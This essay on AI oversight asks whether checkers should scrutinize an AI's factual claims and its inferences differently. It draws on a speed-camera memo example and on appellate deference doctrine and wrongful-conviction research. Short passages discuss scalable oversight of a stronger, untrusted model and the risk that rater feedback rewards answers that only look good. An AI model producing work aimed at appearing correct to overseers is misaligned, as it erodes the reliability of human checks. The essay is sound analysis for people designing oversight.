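# Should overseers scrutinize AI factual claims and AI inferences differently?

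## Checking a claim and checking an inference

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it or, during training, rewards the system for it. The overseer is the person or AI system that does the checking. Overseers seldom have time to check everything, so they must choose what to check most carefully.

Overseers could treat the facts in an AI's answer differently from the reasoning that rests on them. Appeal courts in the United States appear to make a similar distinction. They usually accept a trial court's findings of fact unless the findings are clearly wrong, but they decide questions of law again. Overseers might likewise check a model's factual claims lightly and scrutinize its inferences closely, though the reverse or some other split might be better.

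From here on, a factual claim is a statement that someone can check against a source or an observation outside the AI's answer. An inference is a step that draws a new statement from statements already made. To check an inference, an overseer has to judge whether the new statement follows from the earlier ones, which takes thought and often some knowledge of the subject.

### The speed-camera memo

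Suppose a town has put up speed cameras, and an official asks an AI model whether they worked. The model writes a short memo: "The town had 48 crashes in the year before the cameras and 36 in the year after. Crashes therefore fell by 25%. The cameras caused the fall, and the town should install more of them."

| Statement in the memo | Kind | How an overseer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 crashes in the year before | Factual claim | Open the police records |
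| 36 crashes in the year after | Factual claim | Open the police records |
| Crashes fell by 25% | Inference (arithmetic) | Redo the sum: 12 fewer crashes, out of 48 |
| The cameras caused the fall | Inference (causal) | Ask what else could have produced the fall |
| The town should install more cameras | Inference and value judgment | Ask whether cameras would work at other sites, and whether the benefit is worth the cost |

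Of the two inferences in the middle of the table, the 25% is certain if the counts are right, but the causal conclusion could be wrong even then. The recommendation also depends on how much the town should care about fewer crashes compared with money, fines and annoyance, which no record or calculation can settle. Two officials could therefore agree on every number and on the cause, and still disagree about buying more cameras. In Britain, where a speeding penalty includes a fine of at least £100, critics have called cameras a money-making scheme, as The Conversation's *Do speed cameras really save lives* notes.

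These labels describe how the model arrived at a statement, not what the statement is about. The inference "The cameras caused the fall" is true or false like any other claim about the town. If the model had copied the 25% from a police report, the figure would be a factual claim, because the overseer could look it up.

Suppose that the model miscopied a number, so the memo lists 48 crashes in the year before the cameras when the police records show 38. Suppose also that the reasoning is good, because the town has checked similar towns without cameras and crashes there held steady, so a large fall would point to the cameras. The true fall is 2 crashes out of 38, or about 5%, which leaves very little for the cameras to explain. An overseer who checks only the reasoning, however carefully, will approve the memo because each step follows from the one before. To find the mistake, the overseer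 has to compare the memo with the police records.

Suppose instead that both counts are right, and that the town put up cameras because 48 crashes was an alarming number. According to The Conversation, authorities normally install cameras after a run of unusually many collisions, and such a run tends to end even without cameras. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If crashes in the town happen independently and at random around an unchanging average of 40 a year, about one year in eight will bring 48 or more, and about three years in ten will bring 36 or fewer, so a bad year followed by a decent one is not unusual. Crashes have also been falling over the long run as vehicles and driver education improve, which would lower the second count a little further. An overseer who checks both numbers against the police records will find them correct and may well accept a conclusion that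 they barely support.

People make this mistake too. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* lists comparing results with the period just before installation among the common errors in judging cameras. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) describes a University of Liverpool study in which accidents at camera sites fell by 50% on a plain before-and-after comparison, but by 19% once the researchers allowed for regression to the mean. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) of 50 mobile camera sites in and around North Yorkshire found some evidence of regression to the mean, along with long-term trends in collisions.

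A badly supported conclusion can still be true. Researchers at Imperial College London compared 771 English camera sites with 4,787 other points on the road network and still found a significant reduction in accidents, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’*. So an overseer who rejects the memo's causal step has shown only that the memo gives the town no good reason to believe the cameras worked, not that they failed. That matters if the town is about to spend money based on the memo.

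### Trial courts and appeal courts

In an American federal trial, witnesses testify and a judge or jury decides who is liable or guilty. The losing side can usually appeal. Appeal judges then consider whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the right law correctly, rather than retrying the case. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, they normally sit in panels of three and work from the trial record, without witnesses or new evidence.

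In deferential review, the reviewer lets a finding stand unless it is clearly wrong, even if the reviewer would have decided otherwise. American appeal courts review a trial judge's findings of fact this way, under the clear-error standard. The leading statement of that standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). A woman had applied to run a city's recreation programs, and the trial judge found that the hiring committee turned her down because of her sex. The appeal court weighed the evidence differently and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that appeal judges may overturn a finding only when all the evidence, taken together, leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence allows two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot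 be clear error. The usual justification is that the trial judge was better placed to find the facts.

Appeal courts give questions of law a fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, in which they decide the question again and give no weight to the first answer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), a trial judge had to predict how Rhode Island's highest court would apply a rule of contract law to a dispute between a college and a nursing student. The judge relied partly on a "feel" for that court, acquired over eighteen and a half years on the state bench. The appeal court deferred to the prediction, and the Supreme Court held that it should not have. Appeal judges should still read the trial judge's legal analysis carefully, and it may persuade them, but they may not rely on an intuition that the trial judge cannot explain.

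Deferential review and fresh review both involve checking. An appeal court that defers on a finding of fact still looks at the record. In the memo example, an overseer doing deferential review would look at the evidence for the figure of 48 and accept it unless it was plainly wrong. An overseer doing fresh review of the causal step could read the model's argument, but would then work out what the two counts show without deferring to the model's answer.

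### Who checks AI output

The overseer is often just the user, and many users check too little. The most public examples involve lawyers. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,600 court cases in which AI hallucinations, such as invented legal authorities, have turned up. This is partly a problem of time. *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) points out that lawyers who bill in six-minute increments can hardly verify every piece of AI work. Neat formatting also makes people more likely to believe what they read.

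AI companies also pay people to rate what their models write. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), 475 people judged whether single sentences by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The raters could search the web and got through about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, one person would need a full working day to check the accuracy of each sentence in a 200-sentence report, leaving no time that day to check whether the report's conclusions followed from those sentences.

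Other models can also do the rating. Jain and colleagues trained one that splits a sentence into its separate claims, searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each. A model can rate far more sentences than a person can, but someone then has to decide how far to trust it.

The purpose of the check also matters. If the official wrongly approves the camera memo, one town spends money on weak grounds. If a rater wrongly approves it during training, the approval helps train the model to write more memos like it. Jain and colleagues warn that feedback from people who cannot properly judge an answer may reward work that only looks good. Companies also use ratings to evaluate and monitor finished models, and there a wrong approval hides a fault.

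Extra time would not solve every problem, because some answers are beyond the overseer's ability to judge. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily judge alone. (Some people also use the phrase for checking large numbers of outputs, which is why Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight".) In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a common framing of the problem, in which a trusted but weaker judge has to supervise a stronger, untrusted model. They also point out that an overseer who believes the model knows more is likely to go along with it, even when it is wrong. This is a kind of deference, but it comes from habit, whereas an appeal court defers under a rule that sets limits on when it should do so.

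### Why the comparison tempts, and where it misleads

Like an overseer of AI, an appeal court takes up questions that someone else has already answered, and it cannot redo all the work. Federal appeal courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year. Courts have also had to spell out which parts of an earlier decision a reviewer should trust, and overseers of AI could use similar rules.

Several writers have already tried to apply the courts' rules to AI. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that people review medical AI decisions only on appeal, under standards borrowed from the courts. If the question is purely about accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, the AI may be better at it than a person, and reviewing for clear error would be enough. If the question is whether the model itself is badly specified or unfair, people would look at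 it afresh. Their example is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs, and so recommended less help for Black patients who were just as ill. They say there is little direct evidence comparing ways of involving people in the process.

Others start from the same legal rules and reach different conclusions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that courts defer to a government agency's AI-assisted decision when the agency has properly audited and documented its system. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Schlegel explores having appeal courts review everything afresh when a trial judge has used AI, even matters on which they normally defer, because nobody can see how the AI reached its output. The comparison with courts supplies useful vocabulary, but deciding which parts of an AI's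 work deserve deference takes evidence about what AI systems and their overseers are good at.

Courts distinguish fact from law, while the proposal for AI distinguishes factual claims from inferences. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, but much of what a court calls a fact is something the trial judge inferred. In *Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly applied the clear-error standard to findings that rest on "inferences from other facts". In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018, reproduced on FindLaw), the same court counted "how or why" something happened among the basic facts of a case, along with who did what and when.

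If a trial judge found that the cameras in the memo caused the fall in crashes, that would be a finding of fact, and an appeal court would leave it alone unless it was clearly wrong. Whether state law allows the town to put up cameras at all would be a question of law, which the memo doesn't cover. An overseer who reviewed the model's inferences afresh would therefore be redoing the step on which an appeal court defers. In the X-ray example from the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, deciding that a spot needs a second look is also an inference, drawn from an image, and they would review it only for clear error. Anyone who wants overseers to scrutinize inferences more closely will need an argument that doesn't rest on how appeal courts treat facts.

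## Why appeal courts defer on facts, and how well the reasons hold

Appeal courts may draw their line in a different place from the one proposed for AI, but their reasons for deferring could still apply to AI. That depends partly on whether the reasons are sound for courts, and researchers have tested some of them. The best-known statement of them is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the case about a city's recreation job.

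### The Bessemer City job

In early 1975, Bessemer City, North Carolina, needed someone to run its recreation facilities and programs. Eight people applied, including one woman, Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher with degrees in social studies and education. A committee of four men and one woman briefly interviewed each applicant and offered the job to Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had just graduated in physical education. The four men voted for him, while the woman, Auddie Boone, who chaired the committee, voted for Anderson.

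Anderson complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, which took five years to decide that she probably had a case. She then sued. At a two-day trial without a jury, the judge heard Anderson, Kincaid and all five committee members, and found that the city had turned her down because she was a woman.

That finding rested on several others. The judge thought Anderson was better qualified, because the job covered much more than sport and she had taught, done civic work, handled money and knew about music, dance and crafts. The judge also found the men on the committee biased. One had testified that it would be "real hard" for a woman to do the job, and another had invited only men to apply. The committee had asked Anderson, and nobody else, whether her husband approved and whether she realized the job meant night work and travel. The men said they had wanted someone with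 a degree in physical education, but the judge did not believe them, because their first choice had been a man without one.

The appeal court, the Fourth Circuit, read the same record and reached the opposite conclusion. It thought the job was basically to run an athletic program, which made Kincaid the better candidate. Boone had said several times in her testimony that the committee did not ask the other applicants about their spouses, but then recalled remarking to Kincaid, who had just married, "and your new bride won't mind." The appeal judges took this as proof that Kincaid had been asked too. The trial judge had taken it as a joke, which Boone made because she was annoyed that only Anderson had been asked about her spouse.

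The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's findings ten years after the interviews, without holding that they were right. The justices thought both views of the job were reasonable, and they would have let either stand if a trial judge had adopted it. They could not tell from the paper record whether Boone had been joking. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, wrote that one could easily side with the appeal court, since the case depended on fragments of conversation that witnesses recalled years later. Anderson got back her $30,397 in lost pay because the decision belonged to the trial judge, who had believed her.

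The Court was applying *Rule 52* (2010) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers federal trials without a jury. Part (a)(6) of the current version sets out the clear-error standard and requires appeal judges to bear in mind that the trial judge had the chance to see how believable the witnesses were, which suggests one reason for deference. In *Anderson* the Court gave three more: trial judges become expert at finding facts, a second attempt would take a lot of resources and add almost nothing, and the parties have already put their energy into persuading one judge. Any of these reasons could be true while the others are false.

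### Seeing and hearing the witnesses

Appeal courts defer most to a trial judge's findings about which witnesses to believe, because only the trial judge can notice a witness's manner and tone of voice. The U.S. Supreme Court thought these weigh heavily in whether a listener believes what the witness says. If several witnesses each tell a coherent and plausible story, and no outside evidence contradicts the one the judge believed, the judge's choice can "virtually never" be clear error.

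Manner and tone surely affect whom listeners believe, but it is less clear that they help listeners believe the right people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell whether others were lying. Half the statements in these experiments are normally lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participants averaged 54%, recognizing 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

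The more important comparison for courts is between watching a speaker and reading a transcript, and some of the experiments tested this by presenting the same statements in different forms. People who saw the speaker without sound were the worst at spotting lies. People who read a transcript did not differ significantly from people who heard the speaker, with or without video. Watching and listening did make people more inclined to believe the speaker. Only a few experiments used transcripts, so they could have missed a small advantage for listeners. Still, they give little reason to think that a trial judge is much better at spotting liars than an appeal judge with the transcript.

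Researchers disagree about whether people are so bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong signs or because liars give off too few usable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) pooled studies of 66 kinds of behavior and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. If judges do the same, they will be less likely to believe an honest witness who seems muddled.

Bond and DePaulo themselves object to calling people hopeless at detecting lies. On average, people's judgments of truths and lies differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than roughly 60% of those in social psychology meta-analyses. This shows that people can detect some difference between the two. But a litigant cares how often the judge is right, and people are right only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

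Defenders of the courts can reply that a trial is nothing like these experiments. Participants typically had a brief encounter with a stranger, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which people had training or systematic aids. The judge in *Anderson* had two days, seven witnesses, cross-examination and documents. This is a fair point about trials, but it supports deference less than it seems to, because an appeal judge can read in the transcript any contradiction that cross-examination brings out. The trial judge's special advantage is access to what the transcript leaves out, and the experiments call the value of that into question.

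The even mix of truths and lies in the experiments is also artificial, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this problem by reanalyzing the same data. If only one statement in ten were a lie, people with the same success rates would be right about 60% of the time. But they would disbelieve about 40 statements in every 100, and only about 5 of those 40 would be lies. And when witnesses contradict each other, as the committee members did about the interviews, a judge can't assume that nearly everything is true, because somebody's account has to be wrong.

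*Anderson* provides a better argument for deferring to the trial judge. The dispute over the "new bride" remark was about what Boone had meant, not whether she was lying. Tone of voice helps people tell a joke from a serious question, and lie-detection experiments don't measure that ability. A trial judge can also ask an unclear witness to explain, which an appeal judge reading a transcript can't.

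Neither judge can easily spot an honest mistake. An eyewitness who picks out the wrong man may be sincere, which leaves no lie to detect. Perhaps with such problems in mind, the Court said that a trial judge cannot protect a finding from review just by calling it a judgment about credibility. If documents contradict the witness, or the story makes no sense, the appeal court may still find clear error.

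### Findings that rest on documents

If courts deferred only because trial judges see the witnesses, they would have no reason to defer when all the evidence is on paper. Some appeal courts drew this conclusion, following a 1950 opinion by Judge Jerome Frank. By 1985 the federal appeal courts had split three ways. Some reviewed findings based on documents afresh, some kept the clear-error standard but were quicker to find an error, and the rest treated all findings alike. According to Robins's *Review of Findings of Fact Based on Documentary Evidence* (1985), most commentators favored the clear-error standard.

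In *Anderson* the Supreme Court said that all findings should be treated alike, because the text of the rule made no exception for findings based on documents. Justice Harry Blackmun declined to join that part. Years earlier he had joined at least one opinion that generally took the opposite view. He agreed that Anderson should win and accepted that the majority might be right about documents. But much of the evidence in her case was live testimony, so the Court did not need to decide the point, and Blackmun wanted to wait for a case where the parties had argued it.

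An amendment that took effect in August 1985, five months after the decision, settled that the rule covers findings from documents as well as from testimony. Its wording, "whether based on oral or other evidence", was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026. The committee that drafted the amendment acknowledged the main opposing argument, that appeal courts need not defer to a judge who only read documents. In its note to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the committee answered that the public interest in stability and in saving judges' time outweighed this argument, but it did not try to show that trial judges read documents better than appeal judges do.

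So when the evidence is on paper, deference has to rest mainly on cost and finality. The lie-detection research suggests that this is partly true of live testimony too. If readers of a transcript can spot lies about as well as people who were in the room, testimony differs less from documents than the traditional argument assumes, and deference depends more on the other reasons for it.

### Practice at finding facts

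The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that finding facts is a trial judge's main job and that expertise comes with experience. It cited no evidence for this, but the claim is plausible because people get better at many things they do every day.

Practice improves judgment mostly when people find out whether they were right, however, and trial judges rarely do. Nobody could tell the judge in *Anderson* what four committee members had been thinking in 1975. The Court conceded that even a trial judge "cannot always be confident" of knowing what happened. Bond and DePaulo report that the psychologist Paul Ekman lists poor feedback among the reasons people fail to catch lies. An appeal could provide some feedback, but under the clear-error standard a judge whose finding is upheld learns only that it was not plainly wrong.

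Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. In experiments, police officers, judges and other professional lie-catchers were right about 55.5% of the time, compared with about 54% for everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Judges may well get better with experience at other parts of fact-finding, such as keeping track of a long record or noticing that a document is missing, but lie-detection experiments can't show whether they do.

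Juries also pose a problem for the argument from expertise. Most jurors have no practice at finding facts, yet appeal courts defer to them at least as much as to trial judges. Courts have other reasons to defer to juries, including the constitutional right to a jury and jurors' deliberation as a group. But this deference suggests that courts would keep deferring to trial judges even if practice turned out to make no difference.

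### Findings that the winner's lawyer drafted

If courts defer because the judge watched the witnesses and has long experience, it matters whether the findings are really the judge's. In *Anderson*, Anderson's lawyer helped write them. After the trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why Anderson had won and asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The lawyer sent a long draft, the city objected in detail, the lawyer replied, and the judge issued the final version.

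The Fourth Circuit thought this history justified a closer look at the findings. It objected that the judge had announced the winner first and then adopted the substance of the winner's draft, a practice it had condemned many times. The Supreme Court had some sympathy, having itself criticized judges who copy a winner's draft word for word. It also recognized that a lawyer who has already won may be tempted to exaggerate. The committee responsible for the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had warned in 1946 that findings should be the judge's own, not the "long, often argumentative statements of successful counsel."

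The Court deferred anyway. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own, because the judge had set out the essential findings in the memorandum, the city had used its chance to object, and the final version differed considerably from the draft. At oral argument, Anderson's lawyer had told the justices that the Fourth Circuit had largely adopted the city's analysis of the evidence.

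The Court went further, saying that findings count as the judge's even when the judge copies them verbatim from a draft, so they too stand unless clearly wrong. Its reasons for deference don't support a rule that broad. A judge may think a draft through and agree with every word, but if the judge signs it without much thought, an appeal court that defers is respecting the judge's status rather than anything the judge noticed or worked out.

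### What a second look would add

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that repeating the trial judge's work on appeal would very likely add only "negligibly" to accuracy and take a "huge" amount of judges' time. The claim about time is easy to believe, because three appeal judges would have to master a record that one judge has already been through.

The claim about accuracy is more surprising, but simple arithmetic gives it some support. Suppose a trial judge and an appeal judge each get 80% of disputed facts right, and the appeal judge's answer stands whenever they disagree. The final answers will still be right 80% of the time, because the appeal judge corrects some mistakes but introduces just as many. A second look improves accuracy only if the second judge is better than the first, or overrules the first only when the first is probably wrong, as under the clear-error standard.

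Three appeal judges could decide facts more accurately than one trial judge. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time. In practice their mistakes are related, because they read the same record and briefs and then talk to each other, so the real gain is smaller. Nobody in *Anderson* tried to measure it.

DNA testing let researchers see how appeal courts had handled some cases in which the trial had certainly gone wrong. *Judging Innocence* (2008), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, followed the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. All had been convicted of rape or murder, nine of them after pleading guilty. In 79% of the cases an eyewitness had identified the wrong person.

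Courts had issued written decisions on the appeals and later challenges of 133 of these people. They overturned 18 of the convictions (14%) without the help of DNA evidence. To test whether judges had sensed that these prisoners were innocent, Garrett set aside the death-penalty cases and matched each of the remaining 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state, involving the same crimes but no DNA test. Courts overturned 11 convictions in the innocent group (9%) and 12 in the comparison group (10%). The people whom DNA later cleared therefore did no better than the comparison group, though the test is not clean because some people in that group may have been innocent too.

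Judges had often considered the strength of the evidence and misjudged it. For half of the 133 people, a court referred to the prisoner's guilt, and for 13 of them a court called the evidence "overwhelming." For 43, a court relied on harmless error, meaning an error at trial that did not affect the verdict. In one of those cases, Larry Holdren's, the Fourth Circuit held that false testimony about hairs was harmless, even though early DNA testing had already excluded him.

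These results support the Supreme Court's claim that a second look adds little. That could be because trial courts nearly always get the facts right, or because appeal judges can't tell when trial courts have got them wrong. In Garrett's cases, the problem was plainly that appeal judges couldn't tell.

Even a new trial did not always help. After courts overturned the 18 convictions, 12 of the prisoners were retried before new juries, which convicted all 12 again. The study can't show how often appeals free innocent people, because an innocent person who won on appeal or at a second trial would usually have been freed without a DNA test and so would not be in it. But it does show that new jurors can repeat the first jury's mistake even when they see the witnesses live.

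A reader who knew what to look for could find some mistakes in the trial transcripts. Garrett found improper testimony by forensic experts in 35 of the first 61 transcripts he went through. At the trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard in Montana, an expert testified that there was a one in 100 chance that two people's head hair would look the same under a microscope, and the same chance for pubic hair. The expert then multiplied the two figures and told the jury that the chance of both matching was about one in 10,000. The figures were made up, and the expert also had no basis for multiplying them, since that assumes the two kinds of hair vary independently.

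An appeal judge could have seen the problem without watching that expert testify, and a statistician with the transcript would have done better than a judge in the courtroom. But appeal courts mostly consider the points that the parties raise, and many prisoners could not afford their own expert. Among the 77 people with written decisions whose convictions rested partly on forensic evidence, only 25 challenged that evidence. These cases therefore suggest that the value of a second look depends heavily on who looks and what they know, not that a second look is worthless.

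Garrett later gathered more than 200 trial transcripts for a book on 250 such cases, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Book Explores Reasons Behind Wrongful Convictions*. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (2013) points out that, without a comparison group, researchers who study known wrongful convictions may mistake a common feature of these cases for a cause. The 79% figure, for example, doesn't show how often eyewitnesses are wrong, since eyewitnesses also help to convict many guilty people. Garrett's comparison of reversal rates is stronger evidence because it has a matched group.

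Defenders of deference can reply that the judges did not have the DNA results, and that it is easier to see a case as weak once a laboratory has shown the defendant didn't do it. They can add that the cases provide little direct evidence about the clear-error standard, because these were criminal convictions, nearly all after jury trials. When a court reviews the strength of the evidence behind a jury's verdict, it asks only whether any rational juror could have convicted, taking the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution. That standard gives an appeal court even less room to intervene than the Fourth Circuit had in *Anderson*. Sixty of the 133 defendants argued that the evidence against them was too weak to convict, and one of them won a reversal that lasted.

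Justice Antonin Scalia went further in a 2006 death-penalty case, arguing that exonerations show the system correcting itself and that there are too few of them to suggest a serious risk of error. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Garrett's findings, because the corrections came from new DNA tests, which many of the prisoners had to struggle to get, not from judges rereading the record. As for the second, nobody knows how many innocent people were convicted in cases with no DNA to test. But half of the reversals in the comparison group came on challenges to the factual evidence, which suggests that bad evidence was not confined to the cases DNA exposed.

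Deference can also save too much effort, because an appeal court that doesn't read the record won't notice even a clear error. Justice Powell agreed with the outcome in *Anderson* but worried that busy appeal courts would take the opinion as permission to recite the clear-error standard without examining the record. He wanted it understood that the Fourth Circuit had erred by substituting its own reasonable view for the trial judge's, not by going through the whole record carefully.

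### Letting the dispute end

The last of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasons would apply even if appeal judges were somewhat better at finding facts. By the time of an appeal, both sides have already spent money and effort persuading one judge, and the Court thought that making them persuade three more was asking too much. It wanted the trial to be the "main event". The drafters of the 1985 amendment added that if appeal courts reopened the facts, more losers would appeal and people would take trial courts less seriously.

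Anderson's own case shows how delay can hurt a plaintiff. She applied for the job in 1975 and did not finally win until 1985. By the time of the trial she had already conceded that it would not be appropriate to order the city to hire her, so she could only get money. If every appeal court were free to find the facts again, a wealthy employer could often outlast someone in her position.

Still, finality is worth much more to the side that the finding favors. It did nothing for Paul Kordonowy, who spent thirteen years in prison for a rape he didn't commit after the expert from the Bromgard trial misdescribed the hair and blood evidence in his case. Criminal procedure partly allows for this by giving prisoners further rounds of review after their first appeal. But of the 60 people in Garrett's study who used the extra round in the state courts, only one won a lasting reversal there. The argument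 from finality is therefore strongest in disputes over money, where a wrong finding and a long delay do comparable damage, and much weaker when a wrong finding keeps someone in prison.

### Why courts decide questions of law again

Courts put less weight on finality for questions of law, partly because a legal ruling affects people outside the case. The trial judge's finding about the Bessemer City committee settled one dispute, but an appeal court's ruling on what a law means binds the trial courts below it in later cases, so a mistake can spread.

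Uniformity is another reason to defer on facts but not on law. In *Salve Regina*, the dispute between the nursing student and her college, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that if appeal courts deferred on the meaning of state law, trial judges in the same state could develop the law in different directions, and the result of a case might depend on which court a party had picked. Facts don't raise this problem in the same way, because one judge can find a hiring committee biased and another can find a different committee fair without contradicting each other.

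The Court also argued that appeal judges work under better conditions for deciding legal questions. A trial judge sits alone, has to keep the trial moving and spends much of the time on witnesses. The lawyers also have little time to research the law for the judge. By the appeal, the evidence is fixed, the lawyers have had time to sharpen their arguments, and several judges can discuss the problem together, which the Court thought was perhaps the most important advantage. Its only support was an earlier justice's remark about the value of unhurried discussion. As with the expertise of trial judges, it offered no measurements.

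If discussion among three judges helps with a statute, it should also help with a stack of documents, so the quality of the reviewers can't fully explain why appeal courts defer on facts but not on law. The number of people affected explains it better. Three judges who spend a week on a disputed rule may improve the outcome of every later case under that rule, while a week on one company's invoices helps only the two parties in that case.

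Before the Supreme Court required fresh review of state-law questions in 1991, most federal appeal courts deferred to trial judges on the law of the state where they sat. Woods (1990), in *The Salve Regina College Case*, urged the Court to let this practice continue, and three justices dissented when it refused. A judge who has spent years in a state's courts may well know things about its law that a panel from elsewhere does not.

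The majority answered that any such knowledge will show in the trial judge's written reasons. Fresh review also encourages trial judges to explain themselves carefully. Yet the Court, which gives no weight to a trial judge's unexplained sense of the law, gives an unexplained sense that a witness is honest more weight than almost anything else in the case. The usual defense is that a legal argument can be written down in full, while a tone of voice can't. That is a good reason to trust the trial judge about whether Boone was joking, but a poor one to trust the judge about who was lying if people who read the words can tell about as well as people who heard them.

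## Where courts draw the line between facts, inferences and law

Seeing witnesses testify does not help a judge draw inferences from undisputed facts. American appeal courts nevertheless defer to a trial judge's inferences, as *Anderson* made clear, and Canadian courts do the same. English and Australian appeal courts long did not defer to such inferences, but the English courts now do.

### The curve without a sign

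*Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002) is Canada's leading decision on how appeal courts review findings. It arose from a crash in July 1992, when a driver named Nikolaisen, who had been drinking, lost control on a sharp curve of a country road in Saskatchewan. The crash left his passenger, Housen, quadriplegic. Housen sued Nikolaisen and the rural municipality of Shellbrook, which had put up no sign to warn of the curve. The trial judge put 50% of the blame on Nikolaisen, 35% on the municipality and 15% on Housen for accepting the ride, and the municipality appealed.

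The trial judge had to infer whether a sign would have prevented the crash, because nobody could observe that. The judge also inferred that the municipality should have known the curve was dangerous. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal overturned the finding against the municipality, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored it by five votes to four.

Canadian appeal judges may overturn a finding of fact only for "palpable and overriding error", an obvious mistake that affects the result. The majority applied this standard to inferences too. Alexi's *What is the standard of review for an inference of fact?*, a page from a legal research company, quotes their explanation that many of the reasons for deferring to findings apply equally to all factual conclusions. A trial judge must weigh each piece of evidence to draw an inference, so an appeal judge who draws a different one is usually reweighing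 the evidence.

An appeal court can still intervene when the underlying facts stand, but only where, as Alexi quotes the rule, "the inference-drawing process itself is palpably in error." A judge who multiplied two made-up probabilities, as the hair expert did at Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial, would presumably meet that test. Choosing the less likely of two reasonable explanations would not be enough.

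The four dissenters, led by Justice Michel Bastarache, accepted the same standard but wanted appeal judges to examine an inference separately from the underlying facts and ask whether those facts could reasonably support it. Otherwise, they warned, an appeal court would have to uphold any conclusion drawn from well-supported facts. They saw little reason to believe a sign would have helped a driver who had been drinking and had already used the road three times in the past day.

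The majority thought that this test made it too easy to overturn a trial judge, and that treating inferences as a separate category could lead appeal judges into "unjustified reweighing" of the evidence. An appeal decision published by Nova Scotia Courts relies on this passage and describes the appeal court's role in weighing evidence as "severely limited".

The dissenters were right that an inference can be weak even when the facts behind it are correct, as with the two crash counts in the camera memo. But the judge's inference in *Housen* relied on much more than two numbers. Whether a sign would have helped depended on how drunk Nikolaisen was, how fast the vehicle was going and how much of the curve a driver could see. The judge had heard evidence on all of this, and an appeal court could hardly redo the inference without going through that evidence again.

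### England and Australia

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already made the distinction that the Canadian majority rejected. *Benmax v Austin Motor* (1955) was a patent dispute over whether a device was inventive enough to protect, and it depended little on which witnesses to believe. Viscount Simonds distinguished the finding of a specific fact from a finding that is really an inference from specific facts. Lord Reid added that an appeal court is generally in as good a position as the trial judge to decide the proper inference from proved facts. It should give weight to the trial judge's opinion but should not shrink from forming its own.

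Australia's High Court took the same position in *Warren v Coombes* (1979), a road accident case. It held that appeal judges should respect the trial judge's inference, but should act on their own conclusion if they reach a different one.

In *Fox v Percy* (2003), the High Court confirmed that appeal judges can reject a witness's account even when the trial judge believed it. A horse rider and a van had collided, and each side said the other had been on the wrong side of the road. The trial judge believed the rider. But the van had left skid marks on its own side, and the High Court agreed with the appeal court that these ruled out the rider's account. Three of the judges also mentioned research casting doubt on anyone's ability to tell from a witness's appearance whether they are telling the truth. They saw this as a reason for trial judges to rely more on documents, established facts and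 the logic of events.

English judges meanwhile moved toward deference to trial judges. The UK Supreme Court cited *Housen* in *McGraddie v McGraddie* (2013). The next year the Court of Appeal decided *Fage v Chobani* (2014), about whether a company could sell American-made yoghurt as "Greek yoghurt". Lord Justice Lewison wrote that appeal judges should not interfere with a trial judge's findings of fact, evaluation of those facts or inferences from them unless compelled to. He said that a trial judge considers the whole sea of evidence, while an appeal court is only "island hopping".

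The Canadian majority had made much the same argument, quoting a passage about the insight of a judge who has "lived with the case" for days, weeks or months. That insight is a good reason to defer when an inference depends on many small details, but a much weaker one when the inference depends on two crash counts, which an appeal judge can understand as easily as the trial judge.

Reading a record also has advantages over hearing the evidence live. Jurtas (2006), in *The Narrowing Scope of Appellate Review*, points out that a trial judge hears the evidence once, in the order the lawyers present it. Appeal judges with a full transcript can move back and forth through it, and so may avoid mistakes that the trial judge makes. None of the reasons in *Benmax* or *Fage* rests on a measurement of who draws better inferences, so the change in England is better evidence of what judges thought appeals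 were for than of how well anyone reasons.

### When the facts have to meet a legal test

After finding the facts, a judge usually still has to decide whether they meet a legal standard, for example whether a driver was negligent or a sale was fair. Lawyers call this a mixed question. The answer is an inference with a legal rule among its premises, and courts have had more trouble with mixed questions than with anything else in this area.

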